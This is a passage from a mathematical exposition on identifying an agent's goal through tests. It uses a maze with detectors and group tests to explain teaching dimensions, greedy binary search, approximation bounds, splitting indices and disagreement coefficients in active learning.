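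The maximum can therefore misrepresent the list as a whole. In the detector maze, the average size of the smallest teaching sets is (7 × 1 + 7)/8 = 1.75, and it stays below 2 however many objects there are. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) uses the same structure as an example and cites a general result that the average for any list of N goals is at most on the order of √N.

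The tests in any successful search form a teaching set for the true goal, because their responses eliminate every other candidate. The worst case therefore takes at least as many tests as the teaching dimension. The average number of tests is at least the average size of the goals' smallest teaching sets, weighted by the prior. With detectors and a 50% chance of g8, this lower bound is ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, which is much closer to the true average of 5.5 than the entropy is.

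Finding a goal can still take far more tests than confirming it. If the evaluator knows that the agent wants one of the seven objects, confirming a correct guess takes one detector, but a search can take six. An evaluator who suspects object 5 knows to run D5. Without that guess, they would have to learn which detector matters by testing the agent. A wrong guess saves almost no tests, because six of the seven goals remain if the agent walks past D5.

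### Patterns that no candidate produces

In that search, the teaching dimension is 1 and the worst case is 6. They differ because no candidate produces the response pattern of walking past all seven detectors. An agent that wants one of the seven objects can still walk past the first five detectors, in whatever order the evaluator picks, leaving two possible goals.

*Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995), following earlier work by Mikhail Moshkov, defines a measure that includes patterns no candidate would produce. A pattern here is any assignment of one response to each available test. A specifying set for a pattern is a set of tests on which at most one candidate agrees with it. The extended teaching dimension, E, is the size of the smallest specifying set for the pattern that needs the most tests. If the agent's responses follow that pattern,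 any set of fewer than E tests leaves at least two candidates, so the worst case requires at least E tests.

| Tests and candidates | Counting bound | Teaching dimension | E | Lowest worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors, eight goals | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Detectors, seven objects without the exit | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| The ten original tests, eight goals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any set of objects, eight goals | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

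With the ten original tests, E is at most 3 because each possible set of responses to B1, B2 and B3 matches exactly one goal. It is at least 3 because no two of the ten tests separate g8 from all seven rivals.

In the last row, the evaluator can put any set of objects in the room, so every division of the eight goals into two groups is available as a test. A pattern that always keeps the larger group leaves at least four goals after one test, so E is at least 2. Two tests are enough for any pattern. When a test divides the goals into two groups of four, the pattern keeps one group and eliminates the other. Swapping the members of the kept group, one at a time, for the other four goals ends with the eliminated group, so at some swap the group goes from kept to eliminated. The goal removed in that swap is the only one that is both in the group before the swap and outside the group after it.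 The pattern keeps both of these sets, so the two tests that make these divisions leave only that goal.

This row also shows why an evaluator should calculate both floors. Here E is only 2, and the counting bound of 3 gives the right answer. For the detectors, E gives the right answer and the counting bound is too low.

Specifying sets can also help show that an agent's goal is missing from the list. Bshouty points out that a specifying set for an off-list pattern needs at most one extra test to prove that no candidate fits. In the version without the exit, six misses leave one possible object, and a seventh miss shows that the agent wants none of them.

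Calculating E for a long list is hard, since even finding a minimum specifying set for one pattern is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Bshouty and Makhoul analyze a floor that is easier to find by hand. If every test has a response that eliminates at most e goals from a sublist of n, identification takes at least (n − 1)/e tests in the worst case. With the ten original tests, g1, g2, g4 and g8 form such a sublist with e = 1, because no test makes more than one of these agents enter. The floor is therefore (4 − 1)/1 = 3 tests, and finding it doesn't require checking any of the other patterns. Bshouty and Makhoul prove that the best floor of this kind is never more than one test above E.

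### Halving by majority vote

The extended teaching dimension also limits how many tests a good procedure needs. If T is the lowest possible worst case and E is at least 2, the results of Hegedüs and Moshkov, as Bshouty states them, are

max(E, log₂ N) ≤ T ≤ E + (E/log₂ E)·log₂ N.

The right-hand side is itself at most 2·(E/log₂ E)·log₂ N. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, give a short proof of a slightly weaker upper bound, E × ⌈log₂ N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their procedure has three steps:

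1. For every available test, note the response that most of the surviving goals predict. Together these responses form the majority pattern.
2. Run the tests in a specifying set for this pattern, which takes at most E tests.
3. If every response matches the majority, only one goal is left. At the first mismatch, at least half of the surviving goals are eliminated, and the evaluator starts again with the rest.

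The majority pattern often doesn't match any candidate's predictions. With the seven objects and no exit, for each detector most goals predict "walks past", but no goal predicts it for all of them. The ordinary teaching dimension does not limit step 2 in such cases, so the proof needs the extended version.

Bshouty's proof saves a further factor of about log₂ E by using the majority pattern more selectively. The evaluator first looks for a test that will eliminate at least a fraction x of the surviving goals whatever the response, and runs a specifying set only if no such test exists. Every test is then so lopsided that a single mismatch with the majority pattern leaves less than a fraction x of the goals, which justifies running up to E tests. The best x is roughly (log₂ E)/E.

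The upper bound doesn't help for the maze, because it is higher than the simple ceiling of N − 1 = 7 tests. It is 8.7 with the ten original tests and 14.5 with detectors. The bound becomes informative when the list of goals is long and E is small. For 2²⁰ goals and E = 4, the worst case is between 20 and 44 tests, while the simple ceiling is over a million. Moshkov constructed lists that need as many tests as the upper bound allows, up to a constant factor, so an evaluator who wants a much narrower range has to know more about the response table than N and E.

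### Choosing tests at random

The floor of E holds for procedures that never make a mistake. If the evaluator chooses tests at random and accepts a small error, the number of tests can fall much further than the counting argument suggests. *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning* (Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande, 2026) gives an example. One instance of it has 100 blocks of tests, and the agent responds 0 to every test in at least 99 of them. The other block may contain a hidden 10 × 10 grid of 0s and 1s, with at least one 1. Each test in that block selects some rows and some columns, and the response is 1 if an odd number of 1s lie where they cross.

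With a fixed procedure, the evaluator may get only zeros for a long time. After any 99 zeros in a block, some grid still fits, because each response gives only one linear equation in 100 unknown cells. Ruling out every block therefore takes at least 100 × 100 = 10,000 tests. If the evaluator instead picks rows and columns at random, each test in the active block has at least a one in four chance of returning a 1. Ten random tests per block fail to find the active block with probability at most 5.6%, and another 100 tests then read its cells one by one. The total is at most 1,100 tests, compared with a counting bound of 107.

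Arunachalam and colleagues also prove a general upper bound for randomized procedures that are right at least two thirds of the time. Up to a constant factor, it is Hegedüs's bound with E replaced by a fractional version that is never larger and may be smaller.

### When the evaluator can build any test

Many evaluators choose from a fixed pool of situations, but others can construct new ones, as in the maze with any set of objects. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, study how much this freedom helps when the list of candidates is infinite. Exact identification may then be impossible, so they count the tests needed to predict the agent's responses in all but a fraction ε of situations. This number grows with log(1/ε) in good cases but can grow with 1/ε in bad ones. For ε = 0.001, that means roughly 10 tests or 1,000, ignoring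 constants.

Being able to build new tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the agent approaches objects on one side of an unknown straight line across a floor and avoids those on the other side. If the available positions lie on a circle, a line can separate any one position from the rest, so the evaluator again has to run detectors. If the evaluator can put an object anywhere, Wang and Dughmi's procedure uses at most seven tests to determine how the agent responds at no less than a twelfth of the unresolved positions, then repeats on the remainder.

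For fixed pools, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) had linked the good cases to the teaching dimension through a quantity called the star number. Wang and Dughmi tried to extend this to constructed tests with a synthesized teaching dimension. This is the number of constructed tests that are enough to determine the responses in m given situations, in the worst case over all response patterns, including those that no candidate produces. They prove that this number can stay at 2 or below for every m, even when the number of tests needed to learn the responses grows polynomially in 1/ε.

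The counterexample is a numbered list of goals divided into blocks. Block k has k·2^k goals, and the labels 1 to k repeat in order within it. Each test gives no more information than the answers to two questions of the form "Is the goal's number above t?" or "Is the goal in block b with label i?" Someone who knows that the agent has goal 54 can confirm it with two tests, by showing that the number is above 53 but not above 54.

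Suppose the evaluator knows the block and wants only the label. For k = 1,000, the counting bound for the label is 10 tests. But asking about labels one at a time can take 999 questions, and searching for the goal's number takes about 1,010, because neighboring goals have different labels. Wang and Dughmi prove that combining the two kinds of question helps little. After 250 questions, the evaluator still has less than an even chance of naming the right label. Each test is worth at most two questions, so the evaluator needs more than 125 tests for an even chance. It takes this many because the tests efficiently halve the list of goals without halving the list of labels. Their result does not contradict Hegedüs's bound, which allows for the enormous number of goals in the block.

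Wang and Dughmi therefore propose measuring halving directly. Their synthesized halving dimension is the number of constructed tests, chosen in advance, that is always enough to halve the possible response patterns in m given situations, no matter which patterns remain. If this number stays constant as m grows, repeated halving determines all m responses in a number of tests proportional to log m. They conjecture that the converse holds for infinite lists, so that whenever a number of tests proportional to log m is enough to determine the responses, a constant number is enough to halve the patterns. They have proved this only for procedures very close to the counting bound, which can't use many tests that split the patterns unevenly. If log₂ m + B tests are always enough to determine the responses, then 2^(B+2) − 1 tests are enough to halve the patterns, or 7 when B = 1.

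With a finite list, the first few tests may eliminate few candidates even when a small number of tests is enough to identify the goal. Suppose there are ten corridors with 1,024 objects each, and an agent wants one of the 10,240 objects. The evaluator can test whether the object is in a given corridor, or test one binary digit of its position within a given corridor. Ten tests are enough to find the corridor and ten more to find the object, for a total of 20, not far above the counting bound of 14. But each of the first few tests may eliminate only a tenth of the list, and no choice of fewer than five is sure to eliminate half. A slow start therefore does not prove that the budget is too small. Combining lists like this one, of every size, into a single infinite list does not refute the conjecture, because identification in the combined list is no longer fast.

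## Choosing the test that splits the candidates most evenly

The standard rule for choosing the next test is generalized binary search, which always picks the test that divides the remaining goals most evenly. *Binary Classification* (Erion, Fatehi and colleagues, 2018) points out that this greedy rule looks only one step ahead and ignores how a test changes the usefulness of later ones.

For yes/no tests, the evaluator does the following:

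1. For each available test, count the surviving goals that predict 1 and those that predict 0.
2. Run the test for which the two counts are closest.
3. Eliminate every goal that predicted the other response.
4. Repeat until one goal is left.

In the maze with the ten original tests, each detector divides the eight goals 1 to 7 and each group test divides them 4 to 4, so the evaluator starts with a group test, say B1. If the agent enters, B2 and B3 divide the four remaining goals 2 to 2, D4 to D7 divide them 1 to 3, and D1 to D3 don't divide them because the agent would respond the same way under all four. The evaluator therefore picks another group test, which leaves two goals. Either the last group test or a detector for one of the two can then distinguish them. With detectors alone, all the unused tests tie at every step, so the rule does no better than any other order.

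When the prior is uneven, the evaluator adds up probabilities instead of counting goals. In the earlier example where object 3 has probability 50%, D3 splits the probability evenly, so an evaluator following the rule starts with D3 and gets the plan with the lowest average number of tests.

Since the evaluator has the response table, they can simulate the rule for every candidate before testing the agent and find the exact worst-case and average number of tests. Each step takes at most one pass through the table. Theory is still useful for lists too long to simulate, and for working out how many tests a better plan could save.

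### When a nearly even split always exists

Nowak gives two conditions that together guarantee good splits. Record "enters" as +1 and "walks past" as −1, and suppose the evaluator draws a test at random from some distribution P. Each goal then has an average response between −1 and 1. The coherence parameter c* measures how close to zero a well-chosen P can bring all these averages at once:

c* = min over P of max over g of |Σ P(T)·r(g, T)|,

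where the sum runs over the available tests. If c* = 0, some mixture of tests makes every goal predict both responses equally often. If c* = 1, at least one goal predicts the same response to every test.

The other condition is about how similar the tests are to one another. Two tests are k-neighbors if at most k goals predict different responses to them. The problem is k-neighborly if a chain of k-neighbors connects every pair of tests. Nowak proves that generalized binary search then needs at most

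log N / log(1/λ) tests, rounded up, with λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}.

The proof shows that each test leaves at most a fraction λ of the surviving goals. Suppose n goals survive, and let the balance of a test be the number of them that predict +1 minus the number that predict −1. Take any positive c with c* ≤ c < 1. The average balance over the best mixture of tests lies between −cn and cn, by the definition of c*. If some test has a balance in this range, running it leaves at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the goals.

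Otherwise, every balance is outside the range, and the average can be inside it only if some tests have balances above cn and others have balances below −cn. A chain of k-neighbors leads from a test above the range to a test below it. Each step changes the predictions of at most k goals, and each change moves the balance by 2, so a step moves the balance by at most 2k. Some step must cross the whole range, which is 2cn wide, so 2cn < 2k and n < k/c. Some test always eliminates at least one goal, which is more than a fraction c/k of the n remaining.

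Each test therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 or 1 − c/k of the remaining candidates, whichever is larger. The two fractions are equal when c = k/(k + 2), where both are (k + 1)/(k + 2). If c* is larger than k/(k + 2), the best choice is c = c*, which gives (1 + c*)/2.

The bound works well for goals that can be put in order. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent wants object 5 but not how much. The eight candidates are agents that would walk at most 1, 2, and so on up to 8 extra steps for it, and a test places the object 1 to 9 extra steps away. Every candidate fetches the object at 1 step and none does at 9, so an equal mixture of these two tests gives c* = 0. Moving the object one step further changes the prediction for only one candidate, so k = 1. Then λ = 2/3, and the rule needs at most 6 tests. It needs only 3, because it can halve the list each time. The bound is higher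 because the proof allows for less even splits, such as a test that eliminates only one of three remaining candidates. For a million goals in order, the bound is 35 tests and the minimum is 20.

Nowak finds the same values of c* and k for agents that act when a weighted sum of several features exceeds a threshold, provided the evaluator can set the features to any values. If each of d features can only range from −1 to 1, the number of tests may grow with 2^d. Each candidate might then respond at only one of the 2^d combinations of extreme values (1,024 for ten features), which would make those combinations detectors.

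The bound is not useful for the detectors in the maze. An agent that wants only the exit walks past all seven detectors, so its average response is −1 under every mixture. That makes c* and λ equal to 1, and the formula divides by zero. Removing the exit from the list lowers c* to 5/7, and k is 2 because two detectors give different results for two goals. The bound is then 13 tests, more than the six that are always enough.

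The rule can do well even when the bound is empty. With the full set of ten tests, the rule needs only three, but c* is 1 because the same agent also walks past in the three group tests. The bound is empty partly because of how the responses are labeled. Listing each test a second time with its two responses swapped changes none of the splits, but it lowers c* to 0 and makes the problem 3-neighborly. The bound is then 10 tests, although no sensible procedure needs more than seven.

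Mussmann and Liang weaken the neighbor condition. They let neighboring tests disagree about many goals, as long as some other test can split any group of those goals reasonably well. Suppose there are 2,000 positions around a ring, and each candidate goal makes the agent approach objects in one unbroken stretch covering between a quarter and three quarters of the ring. This gives about two million candidate goals. Two adjacent positions disagree about more than 1,000 of them, so Nowak's bound is over 14,000 tests, far more than the 2,000 positions available to test. But the stretches that start between two adjacent positions differ only in where they end, so testing a position further around the ring splits them. Mussmann and Liang's condition gives a bound of about 65 tests, compared with a counting bound of 21.

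### Finding the best plan

The evaluator can also compare the rule with the best plan for the same table, even when neither condition holds. If the list is short, the evaluator can compute that plan exactly by finding the best first test for every set of two or more goals. It starts with the smallest sets and uses their results to work out the larger ones, since each test leaves a smaller set. Eight goals form only 247 such sets. Twenty form about a million, which a computer can still handle, but each extra goal roughly doubles the number.

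There is probably no fast general method for finding the best tree when the list is long. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, credit Hyafil and Rivest with first proving, in 1976, that finding the tree with the lowest average number of tests is NP-hard. Chakaravarthy and colleagues later proved that, when the prior can be uneven, it is NP-hard even to approximate that average within a factor smaller than the order of log N.

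Finding a nearly optimal plan is hard because it can require solving set cover, the same problem as finding a goal's smallest teaching set. If the exit has almost all the prior probability, the average number of tests is very close to the number needed to confirm that the exit is the goal. A fast method that always found a nearly optimal plan would therefore also find nearly optimal covers, which no fast method can do unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that it does.

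The argument fails when all goals are equally likely, because the exit then counts for only 1/N of the average. For this case, Chakaravarthy and colleagues could prove hardness only for factors below 4, using a variant of set cover that minimizes the average time until each item is covered.

### How far the greedy rule can fall behind

Dasgupta proved in 2004 that if the best plan averages Q* tests, generalized binary search averages at most

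4·Q*·ln(1/p_min),

where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely goal. With N equally likely goals the factor is 4 ln N. When some goals are very unlikely, it can be much larger.

The rule can do that badly. Dasgupta proved that for any n ≥ 2 there is a list of 2n + 1 goals for which the best plan averages fewer than three tests and the greedy rule averages at least n/2. In an example with n = 10, the agent wants either only the exit or one of 20 objects, which come in ten shapes, each in red and blue. The exit has probability ½. The first shape has slightly more than half of the remaining probability, the second has slightly more than half of what is then left, and so on, with each shape's probability divided equally between its two colors. In each test, the evaluator can put both objects of one shape, all the red objects, or all the blue objects into the side room.

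The first shape has just over 25% of the probability and the red objects have exactly 25%, so an evaluator following the rule tests the first shape. If the agent walks past, the second shape has slightly more probability than the remaining red objects, and so on through all ten shapes. Following the rule takes ten tests to confirm that the exit is the goal, and about 6.5 tests on average. An evaluator who instead tests all the red objects together, then all the blue ones, can confirm the exit in two tests. If the agent enters for one of the colors, testing the shapes in order finds the object, and the overall average is about 2.75 tests. With 100 shapes, the rule's average rises to about 51.5, while the average for testing colors first is still 2.75.

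### Equally likely goals

The rule can't fall so far behind when all goals are equally likely. Li and colleagues prove that its average with yes/no tests is at most

6·log N / log C

times the best average C. Since C is at least log₂ N, the factor is at most on the order of log N / log log N, which settled a conjecture from 1999. It also becomes smaller as the best plan becomes longer. If C is √N, for instance, the factor is 12 however long the list is. The rule can therefore lose the most, in relative terms, on lists that some clever plan could search quickly.

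Their proof adds up the average test by test instead of goal by goal. Each test in the tree contributes the fraction of all goals that remain when the evaluator reaches it. For the group tests in the maze, this gives 1 + 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 3. Tests with fairly even splits can't contribute much in total, because each provides a lot of information and identifying the goal takes only log₂ N bits. The lopsided tests form runs in which the evaluator keeps getting the more common response. Within a run, the rule acts like a greedy method for the set cover variant that the factor of 4 comes from, and that method is never more than four times worse than the best possible.

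Li and colleagues also use a grid of goals, which extends an example of Dasgupta's, to show that their factor is the right size. One version enlarges the earlier corridor example to 100 corridors with 2²⁰ objects each, about 105 million objects in all. With the same tests as before, it takes about 70 tests on average to try the corridors one by one and then read the binary digits of the object's position.

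Now add tests that cover certain positions in all the corridors at once, each splitting off slightly more than a hundredth of the positions still possible. A corridor test splits off exactly a hundredth of the goals, so the greedy rule always picks one of the new tests. These narrow down the position very slowly, and the corridors still have to be tried one by one afterward, for an average of more than 180 tests. Finding the corridor first is better because it makes the digit tests useful, but the greedy rule misses this benefit because it considers only how evenly the next test splits the candidates.

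### Tests with different costs

Some tests take more time or money than others. Zhuo and Nagarajan analyze a rule that picks the test expected to eliminate the most goals per unit of cost. They prove that the rule's expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln N) times the lowest possible, for any prior, any costs and any number of responses per test.

Suppose a detector takes 1 unit of effort and a group test takes 2. At the start, a group test eliminates four of the eight goals, or 2 per unit. A detector eliminates seven goals with probability 1/8 and one otherwise, an average of 1.75 per unit. The rule therefore selects a group test first. With four goals left, another group test would eliminate 1 goal per unit, and a detector for one of those four would eliminate 1.5 on average, so the rule switches to detectors. This takes 4.25 units on average, compared with 6 for three group tests and 4.375 for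 detectors alone.

The factor doesn't depend on the least likely goal, because the rule counts eliminated goals and uses the prior only to weight the responses. In the example with shapes and colors, testing the first shape eliminates about 6.25 of the 21 goals on average, and testing the red objects eliminates 10.25, so the rule tests red first. It then tests blue and reaches the average of 2.75 tests.

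### Choosing several tests at once

Szyfelbein's algorithm looks more than one test ahead by choosing tests in batches. It looks for the batch that takes the least effort to run among those that would divide the surviving goals into groups of at most half the list. The evaluator runs the tests one at a time and starts a new batch as soon as few enough goals survive.

At least one such batch needs no more tests than the best plan uses in its worst case. To find one, start at the top of the best plan's tree and follow the response that keeps the most goals at each test, stopping at the first test where every response would leave at most half of the original list. The tests on this path, including the last, form such a batch.

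Finding the lowest-cost batch that halves the list is hard, so the algorithm looks for tests that separate as many pairs of goals as possible. The batch it finds costs no more than the lowest-cost batch that would halve the list, but it may leave up to 83% of the goals. At that rate, identifying the goal among N candidates takes at most 3.65·log₂ N batches, so the total cost is at most 3.65·log₂ N times the lowest possible worst-case cost. If the goals are equally likely, the procedure's average cost is also at most 7.3·log₂ N times the lowest possible average cost.

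### What the factors mean for a list of a given length

These guarantees are useless for eight goals. Even if perfect halving is possible and identifies the goal in three tests, Szyfelbein's worst-case factor allows 33, while an evaluator who eliminates just one goal per test never needs more than 7. The table makes the same comparison for longer lists, assuming equally likely goals, equal costs and yes/no tests.

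| Number of tests | 8 goals | 1,024 goals | 2²⁰ goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect halving | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| **Worst case** | | | |
| One goal eliminated per test | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Nowak, ordered goals only | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Szyfelbein | 33 | 365 | 1,460 |
| **Average** | | | |
| One goal eliminated per test | 4.4 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Dasgupta | 25 | 277 | 1,109 |
| Li and colleagues | 34 | 181 | 555 |
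| Zhuo and Nagarajan | 74 | 635 | 2,378 |
| Szyfelbein | 66 | 730 | 2,920 |

Szyfelbein's worst-case guarantee drops below the trivial limit at about 230 goals. The average-case guarantees drop below it at about 260 goals for Li and colleagues, 420 for Dasgupta, 1,400 for Zhuo and Nagarajan, and 1,700 for Szyfelbein. The lists have to be longer still if the best plan takes longer than perfect halving. Szyfelbein's guarantee also holds when tests have different costs, and Zhuo and Nagarajan's is the only one of the four average-case guarantees that allows both different costs and an uneven prior. The larger factors in the last two rows therefore don't mean that those procedures are worse. All the figures are upper limits that a procedure may never come near.

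The factors are also hard to use for setting a test budget, because they multiply the length of the best plan, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. They are more useful for deriving a lower bound on that length from the measured performance of generalized binary search. Suppose a simulation shows that generalized binary search averages 2,000 tests on 2²⁰ equally likely goals. By Dasgupta's bound, every plan must average at least 36 tests. The bound of Li and colleagues raises this to about 114, far above the counting bound of 20. An evaluator who can run only 50 tests per agent then knows that choosing the tests in a better order won't bring the average within that limit.

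### When the best split stays lopsided

An evaluator can detect trouble during the search by counting the goals on the smaller side of the best available split. Li and colleagues show that this number never grows as the search goes on. If the best test on the current list has only 32 goals on its smaller side, no later test will have more.

Uneven splits limit every plan, not only the greedy one. Suppose 1,024 equally likely goals remain and the best split is 32 to 992. Bshouty and Makhoul's lower bound of (n − 1)/e, with n = 1,024 and e = 32, gives a worst case of at least 32 tests. Dasgupta derives a similar bound for the average. If every test eliminates at most a fraction Δ of the probability on average, any plan for N equally likely goals averages at least (1 − 1/N)/Δ tests. Here Δ is 2 × (32/1,024) × (992/1,024), or about 0.061, so the average is at least about 16.5 tests, compared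 with 10 for perfect halving.

The evaluator can compare this floor with the greedy rule's simulated average to decide whether to change the tests or the rule. With detectors and eight equally likely goals, Δ is 0.219, the floor is 4 tests, and the rule averages 4.375. A better order could save very little, so the evaluator would need different tests, such as the group tests, to lower the average much further. In the example with 100 corridors, the floor is about 50 and the rule averages more than 180. A gap this large doesn't prove that a better plan exists, but it makes looking for one worthwhile. The evaluator could choose tests in batches or look several tests ahead, and here would find that locating the corridor first reduces the average to about 70.

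## Judging a pool in which informative tests are rare

Test situations often come from a source the evaluator doesn't control, such as a random maze generator or an archive of recordings, and the most informative ones may be rare. The evaluator then wants to limit both the number of situations they look through and the number of tests they run on the agent. Looking through a situation usually takes much less effort than running a test, because the evaluator only has to check what each candidate goal predicts.

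The evaluator may also be content with a goal that predicts the agent's responses in all but a small fraction ε of situations. The distance between two goals is the probability that a randomly drawn test separates them:

d(g, h) = P(r(g, T) ≠ r(h, T)).

If the pool consists of the seven detectors in equal proportions, g8 is at distance 1/7 from every other goal, and any two of the other goals are 2/7 apart. An evaluator who accepts ε = 1/7 can name g8 without running any tests, because g8 correctly predicts at least six of the seven responses whichever goal is true. For any smaller ε, the evaluator has to identify the goal exactly. A small distance means only that two goals predict similar responses in the pool, and they may still differ in the situations that matter most.

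### Counting pairs of goals

When an approximate answer is enough, the number of surviving goals is a poor measure of progress. Whether there are two survivors or a thousand, more testing is needed only if some of them predict very different responses. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta therefore counts the pairs of surviving goals that are more than ε apart. A test removes a pair if the response eliminates at least one of the two goals.

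A test ρ-splits a set of pairs of goals if it removes at least a fraction ρ of the pairs, whatever the agent's response. A list of goals is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every finite set of pairs whose two goals are more than ε apart, a randomly drawn test ρ-splits the set with probability at least τ. The splitting index ρ measures how much a good test achieves, and τ measures how common good tests are.

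For the detectors, the hardest set consists of the seven pairs that contain g8. If the agent walks past D1, only the pair of g1 and g8 disappears, and the same holds for the other detectors, so ρ is at most 1/7. It is also at least 1/7, because every pair contains at least one of the seven goals of wanting an object. In any set of pairs, one of these goals must therefore appear in at least a seventh of the pairs, and its detector removes all of those. That detector makes up 1/7 of the pool, so τ is also 1/7.

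Dasgupta proves that if a list is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable, any procedure that reaches accuracy ε for every goal with confidence above 3/4 must look through at least 1/τ situations or run at least 1/ρ tests. An evaluator who looks through fewer than 1/τ situations has at least a one in four chance of finding none that ρ-splits the hardest set of pairs. In that case, every available test has a response that removes less than a fraction ρ of the set. If the agent keeps giving these responses, some pair survives until the evaluator has run 1/ρ tests. Any goal the evaluator names before then is more than ε/2 from at least one of the two goals in that pair. For the detectors, the bound is 7 tests, which equals the worst case.

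For an upper bound, Dasgupta gives a procedure that runs on the order of d/ρ tests, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of tests on which the candidates produce every possible combination of responses. It is at most log₂ N for N goals. The procedure first removes all pairs of candidates more than 1/2 apart, then all pairs more than 1/4 apart, and so on down to the required accuracy. At each step it draws a batch of situations and runs the test that best splits the remaining pairs.

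A computer can easily track the roughly 524,000 pairs in a list of 1,024 goals, although Dasgupta calls the procedure "hopelessly intractable" for general families of goals. To identify the goal exactly, the evaluator can start with all the pairs at once. If every test removes at least a fraction ρ of the remaining pairs, 2·ln(N)/ρ tests are enough for a list of N goals.

### Easy and hard goals in the same pool

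The number of tests needed can depend heavily on which goal is true. In a version of Dasgupta's main example, the situations are spread evenly around a circle, and each candidate goal makes the agent avoid objects in one arc and approach them everywhere else. Let ε be 0.001.

Suppose first that the agent avoids an arc covering just over 0.1% of the circle. About 1,000 such arcs fit on the circle without overlapping, and a test in one reveals nothing about the others, so they work like detectors. Finding the right arc can take about 1,000 tests, and even a 50% chance of finding it takes about 500.

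If the arc covers a quarter of the circle, the evaluator can test random positions until the agent has given both responses, which takes about four tests on average. Binary search then finds the two ends of the arc, for a total of about 25 tests. If the arc covers 1% of the circle, the total is about 120, and most of those tests are needed to get the first rare response. The number of tests for this one list therefore ranges from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε.

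The evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies but can learn this during testing. If 100 random tests all give the same response, the arc is probably small, because 100 tests have a 95% chance of hitting an arc that covers 3% of the circle.

Choosing positions more cleverly doesn't help with the first stage. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) recounts a similar result for situations on a sphere, where a randomly placed plane cuts off a small cap in which the agent gives its rare response. It states that if the cap covers a fraction p of the sphere, the first r tests land in it p·r times on average, whatever the strategy. For a 1% cap, that is once in 100 tests.

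Once the evaluator roughly knows where the arc's ends are, progress is fast at any accuracy. Dasgupta shows that for an arc covering more than 4ε, a random position near the ends separates any two remaining goals more than ε apart with probability at least 1/16. Therefore, ρ is at least 1/32 near the true goal, but only about ε for the smallest arcs.

### Looking through more situations to run fewer tests

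A rare kind of situation can make a hard goal easier to identify. Dasgupta adds a second circle of situations that makes up a small fraction τ of the pool. The agent avoids objects on exactly half of this circle, and the middle of that half points in the same direction as the middle of the arc it avoids on the first circle. The evaluator can find this direction by binary search on the second circle, get the rare response with one test in that direction on the first circle, and then find the ends of the arc by binary search. This reduces the number of tests from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), but the evaluator has to look through at least on the order of 1/τ situations to find one on the second circle.

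The maze with 1,023 objects and an exit shows the same tradeoff. Suppose each of the ten group tests makes up one in 10,000 of the situations in the pool, and the rest are detectors in equal proportions. An evaluator who looks through 500 situations has a 61% chance of finding no group test at all. For a 95% chance of finding all ten, the evaluator must look through about 53,000 situations, but those ten tests are then enough to identify any goal. At one second per situation, the search takes about 15 hours, while running 1,023 detectors at ten minutes each takes about a week.

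An evaluator who only wants accurate predictions for this pool needs neither. They can assume that the agent wants only the exit and predict at least 99.8% of the responses correctly, whichever goal is true.

How well searching a pool can replace building tests depends on the pool. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies agents that approach an object when a weighted sum of its n features is positive. The evaluator can search for as long as necessary but can run only the tests that turn up. Sharma proves that the number of tests grows only with log(1/ε), nearly matching built tests, if the pool meets two conditions. Situations must turn up in or opposite every direction of feature space, and no single plane through the origin may contain a positive share of them. If either condition fails, some pools require on the order of 1/ε tests however long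 the evaluator searches, although built tests would need only log(1/ε).

Sharma shows that when there are three or more features, no search budget works for every pool. For any number of situations fixed in advance, some pool that meets both conditions still requires on the order of 1/ε tests. To choose a search budget, an evaluator therefore has to know something about how often informative situations occur, as well as the list of goals.

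### Testing wherever the surviving goals disagree

A simpler procedure, called CAL after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, takes the tests in the order they arrive instead of ranking them. The evaluator runs a test only if at least two surviving goals predict different responses, and otherwise skips it because the response is already known. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes this as the least one can expect of a reasonable procedure, since it never runs a test whose response could be inferred but doesn't look for especially informative tests either.

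The disagreement coefficient measures how well CAL works. Let B(g, r) be the set of goals within distance r of the true goal g, and let DIS(B) be the set of tests on which at least two goals in B disagree. The coefficient is

θ = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(g, r))) / r.

Once CAL has narrowed the list to goals within distance r of the true one, it needs to run tests in at most a fraction θ·r of the situations it meets. Ruling out the goals more than r/2 away takes on the order of d/r situations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so CAL runs about θ·d tests each time it halves the distance. It has to halve the distance about log(1/ε) times.

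For the seven detectors, every other goal is exactly 1/7 from g8. At r = 1/7 they are all within range, and at least two goals disagree on every test, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1/7 = 7. The ratio falls as r increases, so θ = 7. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses the same calculation for one of its lower bounds. Around g1 the coefficient is 3.5, because the other goals of wanting an object are 2/7 away.

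The star number doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* defines it as the largest s for which there are s tests, a central goal and s other goals, where each other goal differs from the central one on exactly one of the tests, and no two differ on the same test. With detectors, g8 is the center and the star number is 7. For goals that can be put in order, such as how many extra steps an agent would walk for an object, it is at most 2. It is infinite when the candidates are arcs of any length on a circle, and about 2/w when they are intervals that each cover at least a fraction w of a line segment.

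All three measures agree for the detectors, but they can differ widely when the pool also contains better tests. In the table, every test in a pool is equally common, and θ is the coefficient around the goal of wanting only the exit.

| | Seven detectors, 8 goals | The ten original tests, 8 goals | 1,023 detectors and ten group tests, 1,024 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ρ | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| θ | 7 | 3 | 122 |
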